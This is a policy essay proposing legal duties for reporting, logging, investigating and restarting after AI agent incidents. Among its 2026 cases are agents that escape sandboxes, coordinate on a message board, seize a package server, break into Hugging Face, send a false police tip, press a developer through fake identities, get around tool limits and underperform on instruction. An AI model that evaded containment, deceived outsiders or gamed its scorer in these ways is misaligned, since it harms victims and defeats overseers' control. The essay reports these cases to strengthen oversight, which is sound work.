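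People outside AI companies will seldom report an incident to a government first. A European poll found that 81% of consumers with a faulty product complained to the shop or service provider and only 10% to a public authority. The owner of a website attacked by an AI agent will probably write to the company that seems responsible, so the law should let a credible outside complaint start that company's reporting period.

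#### Open models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot see what other people's copies do. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's law, which depends on training compute, therefore misses much of the danger from agents. Their main example is a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto, in which researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from one device to the next) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face.

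They recommend judging risk by how autonomously an agent works, which tools it has and where it is used. They would also extend reporting to the companies that adapt, host and deploy models.

This would cover a bank that runs an open model as an agent, or a company that rents one out to customers. The burden would be considerable, because hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and a small business may not know what its agent did or that a law required a report. It therefore makes sense to begin with large commercial operators and hosting companies. Criminals with private copies will not report their own incidents, so an authority will depend on victims and on the records of internet and cloud companies to learn of them.

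### Where the report goes

In the industries that Wei and Heim examined, regulators generally receive the mandatory reports, and other bodies often run the voluntary systems. A regulator can demand more information, but it may not welcome reports that reflect badly on its own oversight. A body that can't punish anyone can win trust more easily, as NASA did.

The number of agencies that receive reports also matters. Twenty-two US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of them duplicates. By contrast, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then sends each one to the right agency.

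An AI developer with a serious incident in 2027 could have to report it to three American states, the EU and possibly a federal task force. A single federal intake point could pass reports on to the others. If Congress does not create one, the states could at least agree on a common form. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) proposed a similar idea, a single reporting standard for government, industry and non-profit organisations. The confidential channel for individuals should be run separately, perhaps by the testing centre within NIST, which has technical staff and cannot fine anyone.

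### When the clock starts

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The first row of the table applies four common time limits from that day, and the other two rows apply them from earlier events.

| What starts the clock | 24 hours | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July: OpenAI finds that its agents were behind the break-in. | 21 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |
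| 4–7 July: responders find that agents took over the package server. | 5–8 July | 7–10 July | 9–12 July | 19–22 July |
| About 26 May: an OpenAI team notices that agents have reached the internet. | 27 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |

In the first row, the choice of limit makes little practical difference. Hugging Face had locked the agents out a week before OpenAI's discovery, and OpenAI told the public the day after it made the discovery.

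The length of the reporting deadline matters most in the middle row, because the agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July. A deadline of 24 or 72 hours would have produced a report before then, five days might have, and 15 days would not have. If the duty had covered the agents' use of the internet in May, any of the four deadlines would have given the authority about a month or more of notice.

A longer reporting deadline gives investigators more time to get the facts right but leaves the authority less time to act. Wei and Heim suggest a staged duty for severe incidents, with a brief notice soon after discovery and amendments later. Moran's bill takes this approach and requires a first report within seven days. Seventy-two hours seems a better deadline, because New York and Illinois have already adopted it and a company can write a one-page notice in that time without taking people away from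 containing the incident.

The law also has to define when the reporting clock starts. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that California's statute does not define "discover", and advises company lawyers to choose their own definition. If the clock starts only when the company has confirmed the cause, a company can delay its report by investigating slowly. "Reasonable suspicion" is a better starting point because it depends on the evidence available to staff. An alert from a security tool, followed by a look at the logs, would often be enough. OpenAI had both the alert and the log evidence in late June, about two weeks before the break-in.

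### Why discovery matters more than the deadline

Claude sent its false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. Counted from discovery, a 24-hour limit would have ended on 29 September and a 15-day limit on 13 October. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, so it would have met the 15-day limit with six days to spare. The strictest and most lenient of the four limits differ by only 14 days, far less than the 72 days Anthropic took to find the tip.

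A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also favours companies that monitor less, because a developer that never reads its transcripts discovers nothing and so never misses the deadline. Wei and Heim cite research on a related problem, that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records of their incidents.

The law can instead require developers to look, through three connected duties:

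- to monitor agents while they run, so that someone can stop them;
- to log what they do, in records that the agents cannot alter;
- to review those logs within a fixed time.

Suppose a law had required Anthropic to review each run with internet access within 14 days and report anything suspicious within 72 hours of finding it. Anthropic would have had to find the tip by 1 August and report it by 4 August, 17 days after the event instead of 81. This assumes the review would have caught the tip. An authority could test a developer's reviews by planting staged incidents among the logs.

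Large developers can use software for most of this work, as Anthropic did when it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. The cost would be a greater burden for a small evaluation company, which could reduce it by cutting off internet access in tests that don't need it.

Even members of Congress have had trouble finding out whether anyone was monitoring the network traffic. They asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic's reply did not answer these questions, so they asked again in a follow-up letter, which Rep. Casar's office published. Under a duty to log and review, the company would need to have those answers ready.

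### What the report contains

Unlike an ordinary AI failure, which may consist of one input and one bad output, an agent's failure develops over many steps, and the decisive one may have happened hours before anyone saw a problem. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an agent should record. They focused on attacks on agents, but they note that the same description could cover incidents the agent itself causes, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

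The left column of the table lists some of the elements they recommend. The right column applies them to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Information about the agent | What it would have shown in July |
|---|---|
| Functions and permissions | The agents could install software packages but had no permission to use the internet. |
| Tools and connected systems | Thousands of separate sandboxes shared one package server. |
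| Messages between agents | The agents were exchanging credentials and instructions on a message board. |
| Memory and other stored information | Later agents could reuse what earlier ones had left behind. |
| Level of autonomy | No person or second model approved risky actions. |
| Record of each step | The agents went through a customer's workspace at Modal before entering Hugging Face. |

Few companies could complete all of this in 72 hours. The first report needs to cover only what happened, which systems the agents touched, whether the agents are still active, which model they ran on and what the developer has done so far. The full report would add the other details and a provisional account of the cause. Times need to be recorded carefully, because an incident may involve many machines whose clocks don't match.

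Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that a report meant to help others reproduce an incident needs different material from one meant to serve as evidence in court. Reproducing an incident requires the model, its settings and the environment it ran in, while a court needs proof that nobody has altered the record. A law meant to serve both purposes has to require both kinds of material in advance, because a company cannot add this proof afterwards.

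Better attribution, which GovAI also recommends, would make it easier to match reports with what victims saw. For instance, a developer could route its test agents' outside traffic through addresses registered with the authority. This would help with most of the traffic but not with the worst cases, because an agent that escaped through somebody else's service would still be hard to trace.

### What the developer must preserve

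The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short when somebody compromises an agent gradually. The events of 2026 support their warning. In August, Anthropic found a break-in that had happened about seven months earlier, in January. Its model had also filed visa applications in August 2025, which Anthropic didn't find for more than a year. Anthropic would probably have found neither if it had deleted its logs after six months.

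Two years would cover both cases with some margin. After a suspected incident, the developer should also keep the version of the model involved and a copy of the test environment, so that investigators can rerun the events.

Keeping transcripts for two years could conflict with privacy, because transcripts of internal use or customers' work can contain personal information, and European data protection law limits how long a company can keep it. The full two years could apply to training and evaluation runs, where most of the known incidents happened, and a shorter period to customers' conversations that nobody has flagged.

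### Who may read it

New York opened its reporting portal in November 2026. Its law exempts the reports from public records requests, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes. California's law does the same. Companies worry that reports could reveal trade secrets, and a report may also describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned of leaks and of attacks on the systems that store the reports.

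But if nobody outside the agency can read the reports, other developers will repeat the same mistakes and the public cannot tell whether the agency acts on what it receives. Wei and Heim distinguish between security flaws, which are risky to share, and safety hazards, which others need to know about to learn from them. In the July case, the credentials and the exact flaw in the package server belonged in a restricted annex. The fact that agents in separate sandboxes could communicate through a shared server was much less sensitive and would have been useful to every other developer.

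The authority should therefore see everything. Other developers should get the technical lesson promptly, without the sender's name if necessary, and the public should get regular summaries. Organisations affected by an agent should hear from the developer directly, because they may need to change passwords that same day.

### What protects or penalises the reporter

A candid report states what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that such a report would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A non-profit group already sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, and OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". California's attorney general later sued OpenAI too.

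The mildest form of safe harbour keeps the report itself out of court but still allows the facts in it to be used as evidence. A stronger form also reduces penalties for a company that reports quickly, and the strongest grants immunity for the conduct in the report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests a bond that developers pay in advance and get back in stages as they report in good faith.

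The evidence for safe harbours is encouraging but indirect. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report. Their answers may not match what they would do in practice, and their fears may differ from those of a company that also has a product launch to protect. ASRS also mainly protects individuals rather than companies.

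Immunity would go too far, because a developer could ignore its own alerts, let an agent damage a hospital, and escape the consequences by filing a report on time. The mildest form of protection is a better start, because a victim could still sue using logs and testimony. A company should lose the protection if its report is late or knowingly false. GovAI recommends a pilot, which would show whether protected reports arrive earlier and contain more information.

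The duty needs penalties for companies that don't report incidents. In October the White House told developers that notifying it of incidents was "not optional" but, as PJ Media noted, named no penalty for failing to do so. The largest fines should be for destroying logs or failing to review them. Otherwise a company might find it cheaper to have no evidence of an incident than to report one.

### A specimen duty

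The following text combines these choices. A real statute would need definitions, and the authority would have to designate the dangerous capabilities in clause 2.

> 1. A developer that has trained a frontier model must report any event, from training onwards, in which one of its agents exceeds what its operator authorised and:
>    (a) enters or alters an outside system without its owner's permission, takes non-public data, or sends false information to an outsider; or
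>    (b) gets past a control meant to contain, monitor or stop it.
> 2. The developer must also report when it cannot rule out that a model has a designated dangerous capability.
> 3. The first report is due within 72 hours of reasonable suspicion, and a full report within 30 days. The developer must report near misses in a quarterly summary.
> 4. Behaviour that a tester deliberately elicited and contained is exempt.
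> 5. Developers must log agent runs, review the logs within 14 days and keep them for two years.
> 6. Outside evaluators have the same duties.
> 7. Nobody may use a timely, honest report against its author, but the facts it describes may still be used.

Clause 1 depends on what the operator authorised, not on the cause. It therefore covers an agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions, but not a criminal who tells an agent to break into a bank. The table shows how the whole text applies to six events of 2026 and two harmless ones.

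| Event | Reportable? | First report due | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over its package server. | Yes, 1(b) | About 30 June, three days after the alert | Staff who let the run continue might have said that they suspected nothing. |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. | Yes, 1(a) | 23 July | By then the break-in was public. |
| Gemini enters three companies during Irregular's tests. | Yes, 1(a) and 6 | Early August at the latest, since Google heard in late July | Irregular may have had grounds for suspicion sooner. |
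| Mythos 5 uses fake identities to press a software developer during a British government test. | Yes, 1(a) | 72 hours after Anthropic hears of it | An American law could not make the British institute report. |
| Claude sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police. | Yes, 1(a) | 4 August, if the review finds it in time | Anthropic's instructions did not forbid submitting forms. |
| OpenAI cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity. | Yes, 2 | 10 August, counting from its public statement | OpenAI may have reached this conclusion earlier. |
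| A coding agent asks once for a forbidden file, and a permission check refuses. | No | None | Thousands of repeated attempts might point to a near miss. |
| OpenAI tells Astra to do badly on a test and hide it. | No | None | None, because the model did as OpenAI instructed. |

The first row matters most because that report would have reached the authority 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The report on the Hugging Face incident would mainly have added details that OpenAI had not published.

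Claude's use of link shorteners to get around a length limit on its web tools is harder to classify. Anyone can use the shortening services, so clause 1(a) does not apply. But Anthropic set the limit partly to block attacks through web addresses, so the limit might count as a control meant to contain the agent under clause 1(b). A single case like this hardly needs its own report. The authority could publish a list of minor workarounds to be reported in the quarterly summary, and remove a workaround from the list if an agent uses it to cause real damage.

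## What an authority should do with a report

Under the specimen duty, OpenAI would have reported the takeover of its package server by about 30 June, 11 days before its agents entered Hugging Face. Whether the report helped would have depended on what officials did in that time.

### From receipt to warning

The authority should confirm receipt within hours and name an official whom the developer's staff can reach at night. That official needs to find out whether the agents are still running, whether they can reach anyone outside, and whether they hold passwords that still work. OpenAI's run was still going in late June, and its agents had reached the internet in May, so the case would have been urgent even though the takeover itself had harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

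An authority should judge a report's urgency by what could happen next, separately from its severity, which depends on the harm already done. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police was 72 days old when Anthropic found it, so one more day would have made little difference. The malicious software package that Mythos 5 published did its damage in about an hour, and an authority that sorts cases only by the harm already done will reach a case like that too late.

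Developers should warn the organisations their agents have touched, but they don't always know whom to call. OpenAI wrote to the Australian government through a general public inbox, and Anthropic had trouble reaching one of the three companies whose systems its models had entered. A national cyber agency has contacts at companies and in other governments, and can pass on a warning the same day. The warning should give the times and network addresses involved and the passwords to change, even if the cause is still unknown.

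On 30 June, officials could have warned other developers that agents in separate sandboxes were communicating through a shared package server, even though they could not have known that Hugging Face would be the target. They could also have asked those developers to check their own systems.

| Step | What it requires | Who has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt | A staffed inbox | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and the EU AI Office receive reports. |
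| Judge urgency | Engineers who can read an agent's logs | The British and American testing institutes have them, but developers have no legal duty to report to either. |
| Warn those at risk | Contacts at companies and in other governments | National cyber agencies |
| Secure evidence | Power to demand records | The AI Office and California's attorney general |
| Investigate | Power to compel evidence, and staff who can test models | The AI Office, though it waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos |
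| Share lessons | Technical staff and permission to publish | NIST can publish guidance, but developers report to it voluntarily. |
| Check repairs | Power to inspect and to order changes | The AI Office can order corrections. |

Most people with the technical skills to investigate an incident work outside the authorities that have the power to do so. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up. An authority will probably have to borrow engineers from a testing institute for its first cases, and it should agree on the terms in advance.

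### Securing the evidence

Evidence about agents can disappear while officials are still deciding whether to investigate. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July. The day before, agents had gained administrator control over the cluster that ran the package server, so they could have edited the messages before OpenAI copied them. Wijk and colleagues, researchers from METR and Redwood Research who examined the attack, think this unlikely but could not rule it out. Many of their transcripts were also missing small parts, often because the agents' software environment had reset itself. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times.

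The research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents was also unavailable, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and blocked its own researchers from accessing it. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it left nobody able to rerun it to test an explanation, the way Anthropic reran Mythos 5.

An authority should send a preservation order when it confirms receipt of a report. The order would require the developer to copy the logs to a system the agents cannot reach and to keep the model in a form that investigators can run offline.

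Such copies may contain personal data or trade secrets. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans to examine how its guidance on managing logs should cover forensic evidence from AI systems, but has set no deadline.

### What METR and Redwood were allowed to examine

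OpenAI brought in the three researchers, and they agreed on terms on 29 July. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, a benefit they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice after they pointed out problems with the data.

| Visit | Main records | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected | They drafted a first report and raised questions about the selection. |
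| 5–6 August | The same transcripts | OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers also worked out approximate times for individual actions. |
| 15–16 August | A wider set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first | "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was part of an agent's name. |

That agent was one of the main coordinators of the attack. If the investigation had ended after two days, the published account would have misdescribed who organised the attack. The first set of transcripts would also have been a poor basis for estimating how many agents stayed out of it, because OpenAI had selected those transcripts by looking for signs of participation.

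The researchers spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their published report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the researchers' private report to the company, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The researchers state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

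They answered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. Everything else was outside their terms, including:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the agents had compromised other systems, and whether they used the same message board against targets other than Hugging Face;
- how the behaviour arose in training;
- the events of May, and the attack on OpenAI's own cloud after 13 July;
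- whether OpenAI had investigated properly and planned the right repairs.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job", but that their report contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures. The agreed period for the data was 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from the last seven. A letter from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) cites reporting that OpenAI dictated the terms and, incorrectly, that it allowed data from only one week.

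OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike, which helped validate the key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. CrowdStrike's work may have covered some of the security questions, but it was advising the company under investigation.

The researchers were independent enough, within the terms of their invitation, to contradict their host, OpenAI. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, while OpenAI said the agents were trying to get the answers. But one of their footnotes shows the weakness of investigating by invitation. They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and they write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to weigh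 a harsh report against future access.

Members of Congress have had less success. Senator Josh Hawley, who leads a subcommittee on disaster management, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. He also complained that the company's report "redacted many important details", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI for the logs. In a reply published by his office, he called the company's answer "insufficient" because the logs were missing.

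### Learning lessons and punishing failures

Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, point out that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts of the July attack. They want a federal body, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that can compel documents and testimony. Before the attack, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. Peter Wildeford says in Fortune (2026) that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

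The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, but only significant events in other forms of transport. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes. Under the U.S. Code, it can subpoena witnesses and evidence. An AI board could not investigate every agent that crosses a boundary, so it could choose only significant cases, as the NTSB does outside aviation.

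International aviation follows Annex 13, a set of standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. It makes preventing accidents the sole aim of an investigation. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability, though courts and regulators still can in separate proceedings. The idea is that a pilot or mechanic who expects understanding rather than punishment will describe a mistake honestly. At OpenAI, the equivalent witnesses would be the on-call staff who advised in June that the run could continue. Learning why they gave that advice matters more for preventing the next incident than identifying them.

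The principle of investigating without assigning blame applies only partly to AI. A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage that its manufacturer can't hide, but an AI developer holds nearly all the evidence of an incident and may be the only party that knows it happened. Investigators who assign no blame still need the power to seize evidence, and somebody has to punish concealment.

One body could both investigate incidents and penalize companies, but its witnesses would have good reason to consult a lawyer before answering. The EU's AI Office is in that position because it receives incident reports and can fine the companies that send them. The Code of Practice partly addresses this concern by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Outsiders cannot tell whether the power to fine makes reports to the AI Office less candid, because the reports are confidential.

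In California, Cal OES receives the reports and the attorney general brings lawsuits. These roles are not fully separate, because Cal OES may pass reports to other state agencies. The attorney general says OpenAI gave his investigators mostly public material and redacted messages, which OpenAI disputes. If he is right, his investigators got less by subpoena than METR had by invitation.

It is better to have separate bodies investigate and regulate, with a rule about what passes between them. The investigators would publish their findings, and the regulator could use the underlying logs but not what staff said in interviews. Even the NTSB does not separate the two functions completely, because it hears appeals when regulators act against the certificates of aviators and mariners, though it only judges these cases and does not bring them.

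### When to tell other countries

An authority also has to decide which cases other governments need to know about. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, worked out criteria for this from existing AI laws and from public health, finance and nuclear safety. An official applies them in order:

1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for instance for military use?
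3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights get out, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing the incident require several countries?
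7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the official escalates the incident, which calls for international coordination, even if nobody has been harmed. The official also escalates incidents that cause severe harm across borders. A lesser incident with lessons for other countries gets an "alert", and the official discards the rest. The third question is modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues left out intent because officials can rarely establish it in time.

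They then checked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation in ten past incidents, at which question, and on what evidence available at the time. They also changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. Five incidents were classed as "escalate", including a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Claude, and two as alerts. They discarded the other three, including an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

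The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear, but less well for harm that builds up, such as the sexualised images that users of the chatbot Grok produced without the subjects' consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. One image might rate level 2 or 3, so an official who assessed each image separately would escalate none of them. Gomez and colleagues found the same weakness in California's law, which uses the phrase "a single incident". EU rules, by contrast, require financial firms to count computer failures together if they share a cause.

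They identify three other patterns that cause authorities to miss incidents. Laws require a report only once harm is confirmed, when the developer can see only the event that might lead to it. Some legal tests, such as a breach of fundamental rights, are hard to check against a developer's data. And a rule written for separate events cannot handle continuous harm, such as psychological damage among chatbot users. They propose agreeing on a normal level of continuous harm and reporting abnormal changes from it, as banks do with fraud.

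The test is useful for finding gaps, but it does not show how accurate the criteria are. Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, chose the ten incidents and judged the results, and they had no independent list of right answers. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The severity scale also caused problems. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were escalated for their combined severity, even though neither reached level 4 in any single category on the scale's numerical descriptions.

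#### An example with several countries

OpenAI's agents touched several countries between May and July 2026. If the company had recognised the whole campaign at the time, these bodies would have needed to hear about it:

| Who | Why | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| US cyber agency and Cal OES | OpenAI is in California and holds the logs. | A full report and a request to preserve evidence |
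| Australia's cyber agency | An agent reached non-public files in the Medicare statistics portal. | Systems, times and files affected |
| Germany's cyber agency and the moderator of DseWiki | Agents filled a German website with messages. | Ways to recognise and block the agents |
| EU AI Office | The activity affected a site in the EU. | The model, the cause and the repairs |
| Canada's cyber agency | Somebody's agents targeted the national archives, but researchers could not confidently link them to OpenAI. | A request to check its logs, with the link marked as unproven |

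The criteria of Gomez and colleagues give no clear result here. If the agents' escape counts as a loss of developer control, the case goes straight to "escalate". Otherwise, the harm was too mild for more than an alert. One of the ten test cases, in which an agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code, was rated only an alert, which suggests that loss of control is meant narrowly. On a broad reading, most of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California would need international coordination. A workable rule would be to send an alert whenever an agent enters a system abroad, and to escalate if the agent still has access or the same thing is happening in several countries.

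No binding rule requires anyone to send such an alert. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), an American law firm, lists the bodies with which California officials may share a report. Foreign governments are not among them, so a Californian report would have to reach them through the federal government. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that cross-border exchange of information and learning from incidents afterwards were among the most evident gaps.

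Under Annex 13, the country where a crash happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft can take part. The same rule would put Australia in charge of the Medicare case, although nearly all the evidence was in California. Australia would need the American authorities to collect it, which is a reason to agree on the procedure in advance.

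### Checking repairs and allowing a restart

Developers now decide for themselves when to resume testing. When OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations in July, the agents had a new message board within about a day. Hawley has called the decision to keep testing reckless. Under the agencies' October guidance, someone should record the decision to resume and the remaining risk, but that person works for the developer.

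Few governments could stop a restart. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as writing in 2025 that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The Centre wants the government to have emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models. In the US, the proposed Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The EU's AI Office can order corrections and cut a company off from the EU market, but its power over a training run is uncertain because of the dispute over models in testing.

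An authority with the power to halt a model also needs a standard for letting it run again. For a serious incident, the developer should show that:

- its explanation accounts for what the agents did, and not only for the flaw they used;
- outside testers have tried to find new ways out of the rebuilt environment and failed;
- the monitors and reviewers have caught incidents that testers planted;
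- the model no longer repeats the behaviour when restarted from the point where it went wrong.

OpenAI would have failed on the first point in July, when its incident-response leaders did not yet know about the message board.

Showing that a behaviour is rare takes many reruns. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 independent reruns without the behaviour would put its rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Frequent behaviour takes far fewer reruns to detect. Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of its runs in Anthropic's replica, and a model with that rate would have only about a 3% chance of completing ten reruns without such an action (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). But a model may behave better because it recognises the test, so clean reruns cannot make up for weak containment.

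The authority could let the developer resume in stages, first offline, then with a short list of permitted addresses, and later with more agents. Each stage would give officials new logs to check. For a minor incident, such as a form-filling mistake, a signed account of the repair and a spot check a few months later would be enough, which would leave the authority's few engineers free to work on serious incidents.

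Executives who have a release date to meet should not decide whether to restart. OpenAI's executives had one when employees warned them about monitoring. An outside evaluator could check the evidence for a restart, provided the authority, not the developer, chose the evaluator.

Fixing a fault at one company doesn't protect the others. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons across the industry. NIST plans a group in which developers and evaluators of highly capable agents would discuss monitoring and containment. An authority could send that group a short technical notice after each serious case and ask every developer to confirm that it has checked for the same fault. A notice about Irregular's test environments could have reached all the affected developers at once.

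### What authorities have published about the reports they received

Authorities have published very little. Australia's prime minister announced the intrusions there after his government heard from OpenAI, but neither Cal OES nor the AI Office is known to have made an incident public based on a report.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual, anonymised summary of incident reports, and the attorney general must publish a similar report on what employees of AI developers have disclosed. Cal OES had issued no summary by August 2026. Its page for the reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explained how to submit a report but gave no count of those received. Its *Reports to the Legislature* page listed nothing on AI incidents.

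European Commission officials have confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic filed reports, but the contents are confidential. The UK's AI Security Institute published a detailed account of its own incident in July 2026, but it had run the test itself rather than received a report.

A summary could include much more than the number of reports received without revealing any company's secrets. It could give the usual time from event to discovery and from discovery to report, the number of warnings the authority sent, and the share of fixes it had checked. Keeping companies anonymous will be harder, because only a few train frontier models and readers could probably match a description of any well-known incident to its developer.
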